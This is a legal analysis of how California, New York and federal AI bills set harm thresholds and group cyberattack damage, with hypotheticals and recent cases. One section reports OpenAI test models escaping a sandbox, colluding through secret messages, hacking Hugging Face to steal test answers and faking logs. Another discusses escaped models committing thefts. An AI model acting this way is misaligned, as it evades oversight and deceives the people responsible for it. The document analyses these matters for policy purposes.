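An early version of SB 1047, dated 8 April 2024, already allowed damage from several attacks to be added together. It counted damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents". The version the California Legislature passed referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Dropping "related" probably changed little, because a series is normally a set of connected things. Both phrases appeared only in the cyberattack clause. The crime clause counted damage from a model "engaging in conduct", which could mean one act or many.

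Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, harm by any route had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A scheme is a plan that may have many parts, and a course of conduct is a pattern of repeated acts. By September, only "single incident" remained. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for the deletion, but it isn't on the committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents.

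When a legislature removes a phrase from a bill, judges often infer that it did not want the law to cover what the phrase described. A developer could therefore cite the deletion to argue that California considered counting whole schemes and decided against it.

New York's RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate first passed it, had no phrase limiting which harms could be added together. It counted damages caused or materially enabled by a developer's "use, storage, or release of a frontier model". Read literally, this could add up every crime that copies of a model committed unsupervised, for any user, for as long as the model was on the market. A popular model might eventually reach any fixed total that way, so a law of this kind needs some limit on what it adds together. The July draft of SB 53 had such a limit. It would not have combined unrelated thefts for different users, because they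 are not one scheme or one course of conduct.

### NotPetya and MOVEit

Two large attacks show where the three California wordings differ. No AI model carried out either attack, so they test only the grouping rule.

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that spread by itself between computers and made their data unrecoverable. Within hours it had reached companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that the US government had estimated total losses at more than $10 billion.

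NotPetya is probably a single incident, because the attackers released the malware once and did not decide separately to attack each victim. SB 53 supports this reading. It refers to the death or injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, so its drafters clearly expected one incident to have many victims. A developer could still argue that each victim's losses are a separate incident, since security staff often use "incident" for what happens inside one organisation. Merck might then be the only victim with losses above $1 billion, and a $10 billion attack would barely qualify.

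The MOVEit attacks are harder to classify. In late May 2023, a criminal group called Clop began using a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files. Progress Software, which makes the program, released a fix on 31 May. By then the group had copied data from many customers' servers, and spent the following weeks demanding money from those customers. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and more than 90 million people affected.

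The total cost is very uncertain. Multiplying 90 million people by $165, IBM's average cost per stolen record that year, gives about $15 billion, but IBM warns against using its average for breaches of this size. Much of the cost would also not be property damage.

Clop used one flaw and one method, mostly over a few days, which supports treating the attacks as a single incident. But it broke into each server separately and made separate demands. The July draft would have avoided this dispute because the whole operation was plainly one scheme.

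### Two thousand thefts of $1 million

Now suppose that one AI system, without human supervision, steals $1 million from each of 2,000 firms over six months. It robs about 11 firms a day and adapts its method to each one.

| Attack | "Series of cyberattacks" (SB 1047) | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (SB 53, July 2025) | "Single incident" (SB 53 as enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | One total | One total | Probably one total |
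| MOVEit | One total | One total | Uncertain |
| 2,000 thefts over six months | One total | One total | Probably 2,000 separate totals |

The table covers only how harms are grouped. SB 1047's cyberattack clause also required the target to be critical infrastructure, but its crime clause would probably have covered the 2,000 thefts, because they all result from the same model's conduct.

The developer's one good reason to fear a different result under the enacted law is SB 53's third route, which applies to an incident in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. If the AI system escaped once and then carried out all the thefts, a court could treat the escape as the single incident and the $2 billion as harm "arising from" it. If someone had deliberately set the system loose, the same thefts would have no such common starting point. The countable loss could therefore depend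 on how the system came to be running, even though the 2,000 firms would lose the same amount either way.

The narrow wording also benefits an attacker who steals gradually. A system that takes small amounts from many victims is less likely to alarm any of them, and its developer might never have to report the thefts under the cyberattack clause, however long they continue.

### How insurers decide what counts as one event

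Insurers have argued over this problem for decades, because their contracts often set a deductible and a maximum payment for each event. A typical cyber policy treats incidents with the same or a related cause as one, which works for a single company that suffers several connected break-ins. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, face a problem closer to the one SB 53 raises, because they have to decide which losses at different companies count as one event.

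English courts distinguish an event from a cause. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords described an event as something that happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. A cause can be something broader, such as a continuing state of affairs. To decide whether several losses are one event, courts and arbitrators look at how closely they match in time, place, cause and the intentions of the people responsible. An arbitrator used this approach when hijackers blew up three airliners within minutes of each other at Dawson's Field in Jordan in 1970, and found that the losses were one event.

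A shared plan is not enough to make two attacks a single event. In 2013 an English court upheld arbitrators' decision that the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were two events under certain reinsurance contracts, even though the same group had planned both. The decision is a useful guide to the words California deleted, because the attacks were plainly one scheme but, on the arbitrators' approach, not a single event.

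Reinsurers also use time limits. An "hours clause" in a contract for storm damage may group all losses from one storm within, for example, 72 hours. In the cases above, a 72-hour limit would include most of NotPetya's damage and many of the MOVEit break-ins. It would group only about 33 of the 2,000 thefts, totaling $33 million. The window would have to be slightly longer than three months for the total to exceed $1 billion.

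Drafters can borrow two workable models from insurers. A law can group harms by cause, which would probably include all 2,000 thefts because the same AI system committed them. Or it can group all attacks by one system within a fixed period, such as a year. The fixed period is easier to apply, although someone still has to show that the same system was responsible. Grouping by location is much less useful for cyberattacks than for storms, since one piece of malware can damage computers on several continents within minutes.

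### From "enable" to "contribute"

The rule connecting the harm to the model has changed even more often than the grouping rule. In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a dangerous capability under SB 1047 as one that enabled harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. By June, according to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the test had become whether a model could "cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text required harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model.

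New York tried several wordings for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. An earlier New York State Senate draft counted such harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version the legislature first passed replaced this with the stricter "substantial factor" test. Both versions used "caused or materially enabled" as the basic link between the harm and the model.

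SB 53 and the later New York and Illinois acts use "materially contribute". "Contribute" is a wider word than "enable", which means making harm possible, or at least much easier. A model can contribute to harm just by adding to it, for instance by making an attack spread further than it otherwise would.

It is unclear how much contribution is "material". Since 1991, California courts have generally asked whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing an injury, which requires more than a remote or trivial role. British courts have used the phrase "material contribution" since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a case about a steelworker who became ill after breathing dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because its share of the dust was more than negligible. That decision doesn't bind American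 courts, but it suggests a low standard.

SB 53 also does not divide the damage between contributors. If a model contributes materially to an attack that destroys $2 billion of property, the whole $2 billion counts, even if other software carried out most of the attack. But if the model broke into the systems of 200 of the 1,000 victims and had nothing to do with the rest, only those 200 victims' losses count.

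The wider word "contribute" matters less for cyberattacks than for cases where a model only helps a person make a weapon. The cyberattack clause requires the model to carry out the attack by itself, and a model that does so has nearly always contributed materially to the damage.

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also requires the contribution to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, but it doesn't require any fault. If thieves steal a carelessly protected model and it then attacks a bank, the harm can still meet the definition even though the developer never released the model.

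### Public information and other software

Both California texts exclude some harm that the model did little to cause. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model. SB 53 excludes risks from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

Some of the changes widen the exclusion and others narrow it. SB 53 does not require the source to be accessible to an ordinary person, so the exclusion may apply even if the source is an obscure technical paper. But if a model assembles a working method from facts scattered across 40 such papers, its answer is not substantially similar to any of them, and the exclusion probably does not apply. SB 53 also disregards information that people can get only from another foundation model. Under SB 1047, a developer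 could have pointed to a smaller AI model that gave the same answer, as long as that model was not a covered model and ordinary people could use it.

The exclusion for public information was important under SB 1047 because the bill's cyberattack clause included "precise instructions". It matters much less under SB 53, whose clause depends on conduct. For example, if a model reads a public description of a software flaw and uses it, without supervision, to shut down a port, the harm comes from the model's actions, not from information it gave anyone.

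The exclusion for other software matters because AI systems rarely attack using only a model. Anthropic found that the 2025 spying campaign relied mainly on freely available security testing tools, which Claude operated. SB 1047 excluded harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause it. A developer could have argued that a password-cracking program could crack passwords just as well before the model started it. SB 53 requires only that the model contributed materially to the harm, and a model that chooses the target and runs the tools plainly does.

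In SB 53, this exclusion nearly repeats the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. It does clarify cases where the model's role is incidental. If an attack program uses a frontier model only to translate its ransom notes, the damage to the victim's computers is not attributed to the model.

### A flaw that people would have found a month later

The hardest cases are those where the harm might have happened anyway. Suppose an unsupervised model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used backup program on 1 March and uses it the same day to destroy data that will cost $2 billion to restore. Human criminals studying the same program would have found the flaw on 1 April.

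SB 1047's early test gives no clear answer because the April 2024 text did not specify for whom the attack had to be more difficult. Without the model, the attack would not have been much more difficult for the human team, which needed only another month, but it would have been far more difficult for almost anyone else.

The later tests are easier to apply. The model carried out the attack, so it caused the harm under SB 1047 and materially contributed to it under SB 53. Courts do not usually excuse a person who causes a loss just because someone else would have caused it later. An arsonist is still responsible for burning down a house that a wildfire would have destroyed a month later, although a court might award the owner less money.

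A policymaker may still want to know how much harm the model added. That depends on whether the software's maker would have fixed the flaw during March. If there was a 60 percent chance of a fix, the expected extra damage is:

> 0.60 × $2 billion = $1.2 billion

With a 30 percent chance, the added harm is only $600 million. If SB 53 counted only added harm, the same attack would fall above or below its $1 billion threshold depending on a guess about the software maker's plans. The trade groups asked for something similar, a focus on "marginal risk", but the definition has no general rule for subtracting harm that would have happened anyway.

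Such a rule would also invite claims that are hard to check. A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret software flaws in a year, or roughly half a percent a month. By that estimate, a developer who claims that people were about to find the same flaw is usually wrong. But the study predates AI systems that can search for flaws, so independent discovery may now be much faster. If another company's model would have found the flaw a week later, the added harm from either model could look small.

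### Who holds the evidence

The best evidence of a model's role is a record of the instructions it received and the commands it issued, with the time of each. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer usually has this record. Victims have traces of the intrusion on their own machines, which may show what happened but not whether a model or a person did it. The maker of the attacked software knows when it first heard of the flaw and whether a fix was being prepared. Investigators can also give the same model the unpatched software to see whether it finds the flaw again, then repeat the test with older models and human experts.

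SB 1047 would have made this work easier. It would have required developers to keep their test records for as long as the model was available plus five years. They would also have had to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm from them, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to that model. The April 2024 version would have extended this duty to identifying the user responsible.

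AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no such duty. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer must therefore decide whether its own model made a material contribution, usually from records that nobody else has seen. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only the developers' reports.

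New York and Illinois require developers to report sooner and on less evidence. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's text has the same standard, so developers in either state can't wait for proof of exactly what their models did. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm.

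From 2028, Illinois will let independent auditors see all the material they reasonably need, but their task is to check compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor might confirm that a company has a sound procedure for investigating incidents without examining whether it judged a particular attack correctly.

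## How the thresholds work before any harm has happened

Most duties in SB 53 apply before anything has gone wrong. Before releasing a model, a large developer must assess whether it might contribute to harm above the severity threshold. At that stage the 50-person and billion-dollar figures set the amount of harm to forecast, but a forecast also needs a probability. SB 53 doesn't give one and refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk".

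### Foreseeable, material and unreasonable risks

In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, even without predicting the particular victim or method. A risk is material if it is large enough to affect a decision. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines neither word, so a court would have to decide how likely a billion-dollar attack must be before the risk of one is material. The threshold surely lies between one in a billion and one in ten, but that is a wide range.

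The definition also puts the size of the harm ahead of its likelihood. Compare two hypothetical risks:

> 0.1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss: expected loss of $10 million
>
> 60 percent chance of a $900 million loss: expected loss of $540 million

The second risk has an expected loss 54 times larger, but only the first can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the second could never cause more than $1 billion of damage. An insurer would worry more about the second, but a legislature might have good reason to single out the first, since a society can absorb many moderate losses more easily than one enormous one.

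SB 1047's ban on release applied to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court would probably have interpreted that phrase with the help of negligence law. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is unreasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For the first risk above, that product is $10 million, so a developer would have to pay for a $4 million safeguard that removed the risk, but not for a $50 million one.

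Under SB 1047, a company could have released a model with a foreseeable and material risk of critical harm if it had taken every precaution that was worth its cost. SB 53 has no such balancing test, so a large developer must assess and disclose a catastrophic risk even if the model's benefits clearly justify it. The phrase in SB 53 therefore covers more risks than SB 1047's.

### From dollars to tests of ability

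SB 53 leaves companies to work out which AI capabilities could lead to a billion-dollar attack. A large developer's plan must describe how it sets thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and it may use several tiers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans.

No test of a model measures dollars. Evaluators typically give the model practice targets, such as a simulated company network, and record how often it breaks in. Getting from that result to SB 53's threshold takes several assumptions. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, criminals would make 200 serious attempts a year with it, and 1 percent of the successful attacks would cost more than $1 billion:

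> 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1 such attacks a year

That is one such attack every ten years. If only 0.1 percent of successful attacks would cost that much, the estimate falls to one a century. Only the 5 percent comes from the test. The other numbers are judgements about criminals and their victims, and two careful companies could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

Companies' published frameworks mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, rather than by calculating the harm it might cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without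 human help.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one cyber level. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. That framework covers cyberattacks and sorts models into capability tiers.

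OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is at least 200 times the one in SB 53, and the number of people is about 40 times SB 53's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses the word "severe" without a dollar figure.

Some very destructive attacks meet the definition in California's SB 53 but not OpenAI's. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that caused more than $10 billion in losses, would be far above SB 53's threshold if enough of those losses were property damage, but not close to OpenAI's. A company that looked only for harm on OpenAI's scale could miss risks that SB 53 requires it to assess. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets could cause harm on either scale.

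Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra had reached one of these levels, a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules at the time, after its models attacked another company in July, so the 2025 definitions may not last.

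### The Midas Project's complaint

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes what could have become the first test of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered a commitment in OpenAI's own framework to have safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Because SB 53 makes these frameworks binding, breaking that commitment would also break state law.

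OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, only proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

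The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no public finding or penalty appears to have followed.

The reported dispute concerned the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written itself, not whether the model might cause $1 billion of damage or injure more than 50 people. Once a company has a framework, its compliance depends mainly on its own labels and much less on the figures in the statute. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called SB 53's requirements a low floor. He said a company need only choose a voluntary plan, follow it and be honest about it.

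### A $900 million attack that injures nobody

The figures matter more after an attack, when a developer has to decide whether to report it. Suppose a criminal orders a frontier model to sabotage a shipping company, then leaves it to work alone. The model wipes the company's systems and causes $900 million in property damage, but nobody is hurt. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

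| Kind of incident | Does this attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights, which results in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not, because the damage is below $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of the model, which causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Only if the model also deceived its developer |

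In the second row, a developer that prefers not to report has the better argument, because a risk normally materialises when the feared outcome occurs, and here that outcome is a loss of more than $1 billion. A regulator could still disagree if the developer had foreseen a $5 billion attack of exactly this kind and the shipping company's staff stopped it at $900 million. The regulator could say that the risk had materialised and that quick work had limited the harm. The phrase "harm resulting from" sets no minimum of its own.

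The fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm. A model that fooled its developer's monitoring system and then did nothing destructive might be reportable, while the $900 million attack might not be. Reporting deception makes some sense because it can be a warning of worse to come, but SB 53 does not treat a $900 million attack as a warning, although it is one too.

The attack would still affect the developer's other duties. After a $900 million loss, the developer could hardly claim that a $1.1 billion loss was unforeseeable, so a large developer's next risk assessment should cover such attacks. But the developer might not publish it until it releases its next model, which could be months later.

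### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack exposed the same gap in July 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Constantin reports two models, while KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three.

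Mission Local, citing a report by the AI research nonprofit METR, says that around 1,200 copies of the models found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, likewise concluded that three of the four kinds of incident did not apply, but it was less sure about the fourth, deception of the developer.

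The faked logs may fit that fourth category, because they look like a deceptive technique for getting around OpenAI's monitoring. The agents were taking a test at the time, but SB 53 excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of deception. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. The 50-person and billion-dollar figures are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they still matter even though this kind of incident requires no harm. A regulator would have to argue that agents that would break into a company for test answers had made a far larger attack more likely. That argument is plausible, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

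OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It proposed that the law cover models still in training or evaluation, and that developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This wording sets no minimum amount of damage, so it would cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover the sabotage of the shipping company, even if the model were still in testing, because destroying data does not necessarily reveal it to anyone.

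Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting, because SB 1047's category for models that acted without a user's request would not have required an injury. But like SB 53's deception category, it would have left room to dispute whether the risk of critical harm had increased.

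California's officials could still investigate without a mandatory report. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena for more details about the security of its models. But such an investigation usually starts only after officials hear about an incident, and here they could have learned of it from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

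### The FRONTIER Act

Two proposed federal laws use the same figures as SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced one of them in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, but its clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also covers a "cyber weapon". Under that clause, a model's assistance counts if it "is not publicly available". A model that writes malicious software for a human gang could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under this bill, but not under SB 53's cyberattack clause. The bill's definitions do not specify what a cyber weapon is.

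The bill also removes the requirement of death or injury from two kinds of critical safety incident, theft of model weights and loss of control. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. It is less certain that a developer would have to report the $900 million attack. The developer would have to if the model had escaped its control, but if a criminal had deliberately used the model, the developer could say that nobody had lost control of it. The bill has no separate category for costly attacks below $1 billion, so it only partly closes the gap in SB 53.

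Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let the government, through the Secretary of Commerce, suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Catastrophic risk" already means a risk of future harm, so the definition, read literally, covers a risk that exists now even if the harm might be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could restrict any model that already posed a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar attack.

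A developer would answer that "imminent" must narrow the power, and that the harm itself has to be close. That reading is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but it could make the power almost useless against cyberattacks. According to KQED, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face within hours. The Secretary might need longer than that to make a written finding. The drafters could settle this by stating whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

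The bill also contains a balancing test similar to the one implied by "unreasonable risk". The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The organisations would report at least every six months. If one found that a model failed the test and posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill does not list failing the test itself as a violation by these developers, so a model with unacceptable but distant risks might stay on the market.

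### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says that the government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage, or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

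The draft would make blocking a model much harder than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

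The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a future attack might cross the threshold, using the kind of estimate described earlier for company tests. The developer's lawyers could challenge each assumption, from the number of attackers to the share of attacks that would cost more than $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would make the estimate and could issue an order without first going to court.

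| Text | Forecast that triggers the rule | Consequence | Who applies the test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The developer may not release the model | The developer |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of harm above the threshold | A large developer must assess and disclose the risk | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | "Present or impending catastrophic risk" | The government may suspend or restrict the model | The Secretary of Commerce |
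| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | The government may ask for an order blocking the model | A federal court |

Both federal proposals would override SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Hashim is very critical of the draft overall, but thinks some parts of it improve on the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

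### Are the thresholds too high?

LawAI called SB 53's figures "an exceptionally high bar for what is a basic, low-cost reporting requirement" and added that governments would presumably want the information before mass harm occurs. This criticism is persuasive for incident reports, because they are short and the act exempts them from California's public records law, which reduces the commercial cost to the developer.

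The same figures are easier to defend as a condition for blocking a model, because a mistaken block could cost the developer billions of dollars and deprive users of something valuable.

Another objection, a moral one, is that the threshold sounds like a number of deaths that the law is willing to accept. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, frames it this way by asking how many people must face death or serious injury before AI becomes a catastrophic threat, and giving Anthropic's answer as more than 50. For SB 53 this is mostly a misunderstanding, because ordinary criminal and negligence law still applies from the first death. The objection is stronger against a federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models. If a model seemed likely to kill 40 people in one attack, the harm would be too small for the federal blocking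 power, and the state laws would no longer apply either.

Supporters of high thresholds value their narrow scope. Congressman Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models and gives companies "clear rules of the road". But the bill already limits its scope by company size. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Companies of that size could easily afford to report smaller attacks.

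Fixed figures are clearer than "mass casualties", but they help more after an attack than before one. Once the damage has been estimated, a developer can compare it with $1 billion. When it assesses a new model, it still has to guess how likely an attack of that size is and whether that likelihood is material.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer submits. If the threshold were very low, thousands of reports about minor break-ins could hide the few that matter. This is a good reason to exclude trivial incidents, but it doesn't explain a cutoff as high as $1 billion. A rule could require reports of any unsupervised break-in to another organisation's systems, or of any unsupervised attack that causes more than, say, $10 million of damage.

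John Bailey defends the states' general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer (lead writer), Ziosi and colleagues, also describes SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. The report says California will need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

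Such a high reporting threshold is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Billion-dollar attacks are rare, so a law that requires few reports of smaller ones will produce very little evidence. Smaller attacks are more common, and reports of them could show whether models are becoming more dangerous before a model causes a catastrophe.

The figures could be hard to change later, particularly in a federal law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it has regular chances to update SB 53. Congress acts less often. ARI also wants a federal law to require companies to avoid releases that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, much as SB 1047 would have done.

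Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act as flexible because it relies on licensed outside organisations and does not write detailed technical standards into law. The Commerce Department could raise the computing-power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers the bill covers, but only Congress could change the 50-person and billion-dollar figures in the severity threshold.

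## How international rules measure serious cyber harm

Scientists, not governments, wrote the closest international counterpart to the states' cyberattack clause. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI researchers from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One would rule out any AI system that can, without human direction, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

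Like SB 53's clause, this red line combines an attack, a lack of human control and a minimum amount of harm. But it uses the word "serious" where SB 53 uses a number. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes deaths and injuries, though the statement gives no way to compare them with money.

The Beijing statement bars the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks as well as the attacks themselves, but it gives no number for "serious." OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to. If "serious" means a loss of $1 million, it would be hard to argue that such models lack the forbidden ability. If it means $1 billion, the break-in alone is much weaker evidence that they have it. Two governments could therefore both accept the statement and disagree about whether AI companies have already crossed the red line.

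The Beijing participants knew that their red lines needed more work. They called for methods to make the lines testable before any real risk of crossing them arose, and wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, for instance through "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". But a developer can't give a quantitative guarantee about "serious" losses until someone defines "serious" as a number. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would have developers show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

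### Proposals since Beijing

The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who reacted enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But later proposals mostly don't specify how much harm is too much. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of something a red line could forbid. This example sets no minimum level of harm, so it would treat hacking a corner shop the same as hacking a power company.

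The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisers' example for cyberattacks is a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At a minimum, they would include three abilities:

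- helping novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords
- carrying out every stage of an attack on well-defended critical infrastructure without human help
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them

This approach resembles SB 1047's target requirement more than SB 53's severity threshold. It doesn't specify how long a disruption must last or how many people it must affect. The organisers stress that the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

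Some of those people were among the 76 experts from 16 countries who met in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) says one aim of the meeting was to find paths to "measurable and enforceable" thresholds. On cyberattacks, however, participants discussed banning models that can communicate in hidden codes and keeping unaudited models away from sensitive data. Neither proposal specifies an amount of harm. When discussing AI systems that improve themselves, they warned that any limit on a continuous process would look arbitrary. A limit on damage would look arbitrary too, because damage also increases continuously.

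IDAIS addressed cyberattacks again in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only governments have now. The university's account mentions protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards, but no severity threshold. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report that lists offensive cyber capabilities among four categories of extreme risk, which identifies a possible subject for a rule but not the threshold at which the rule would apply.

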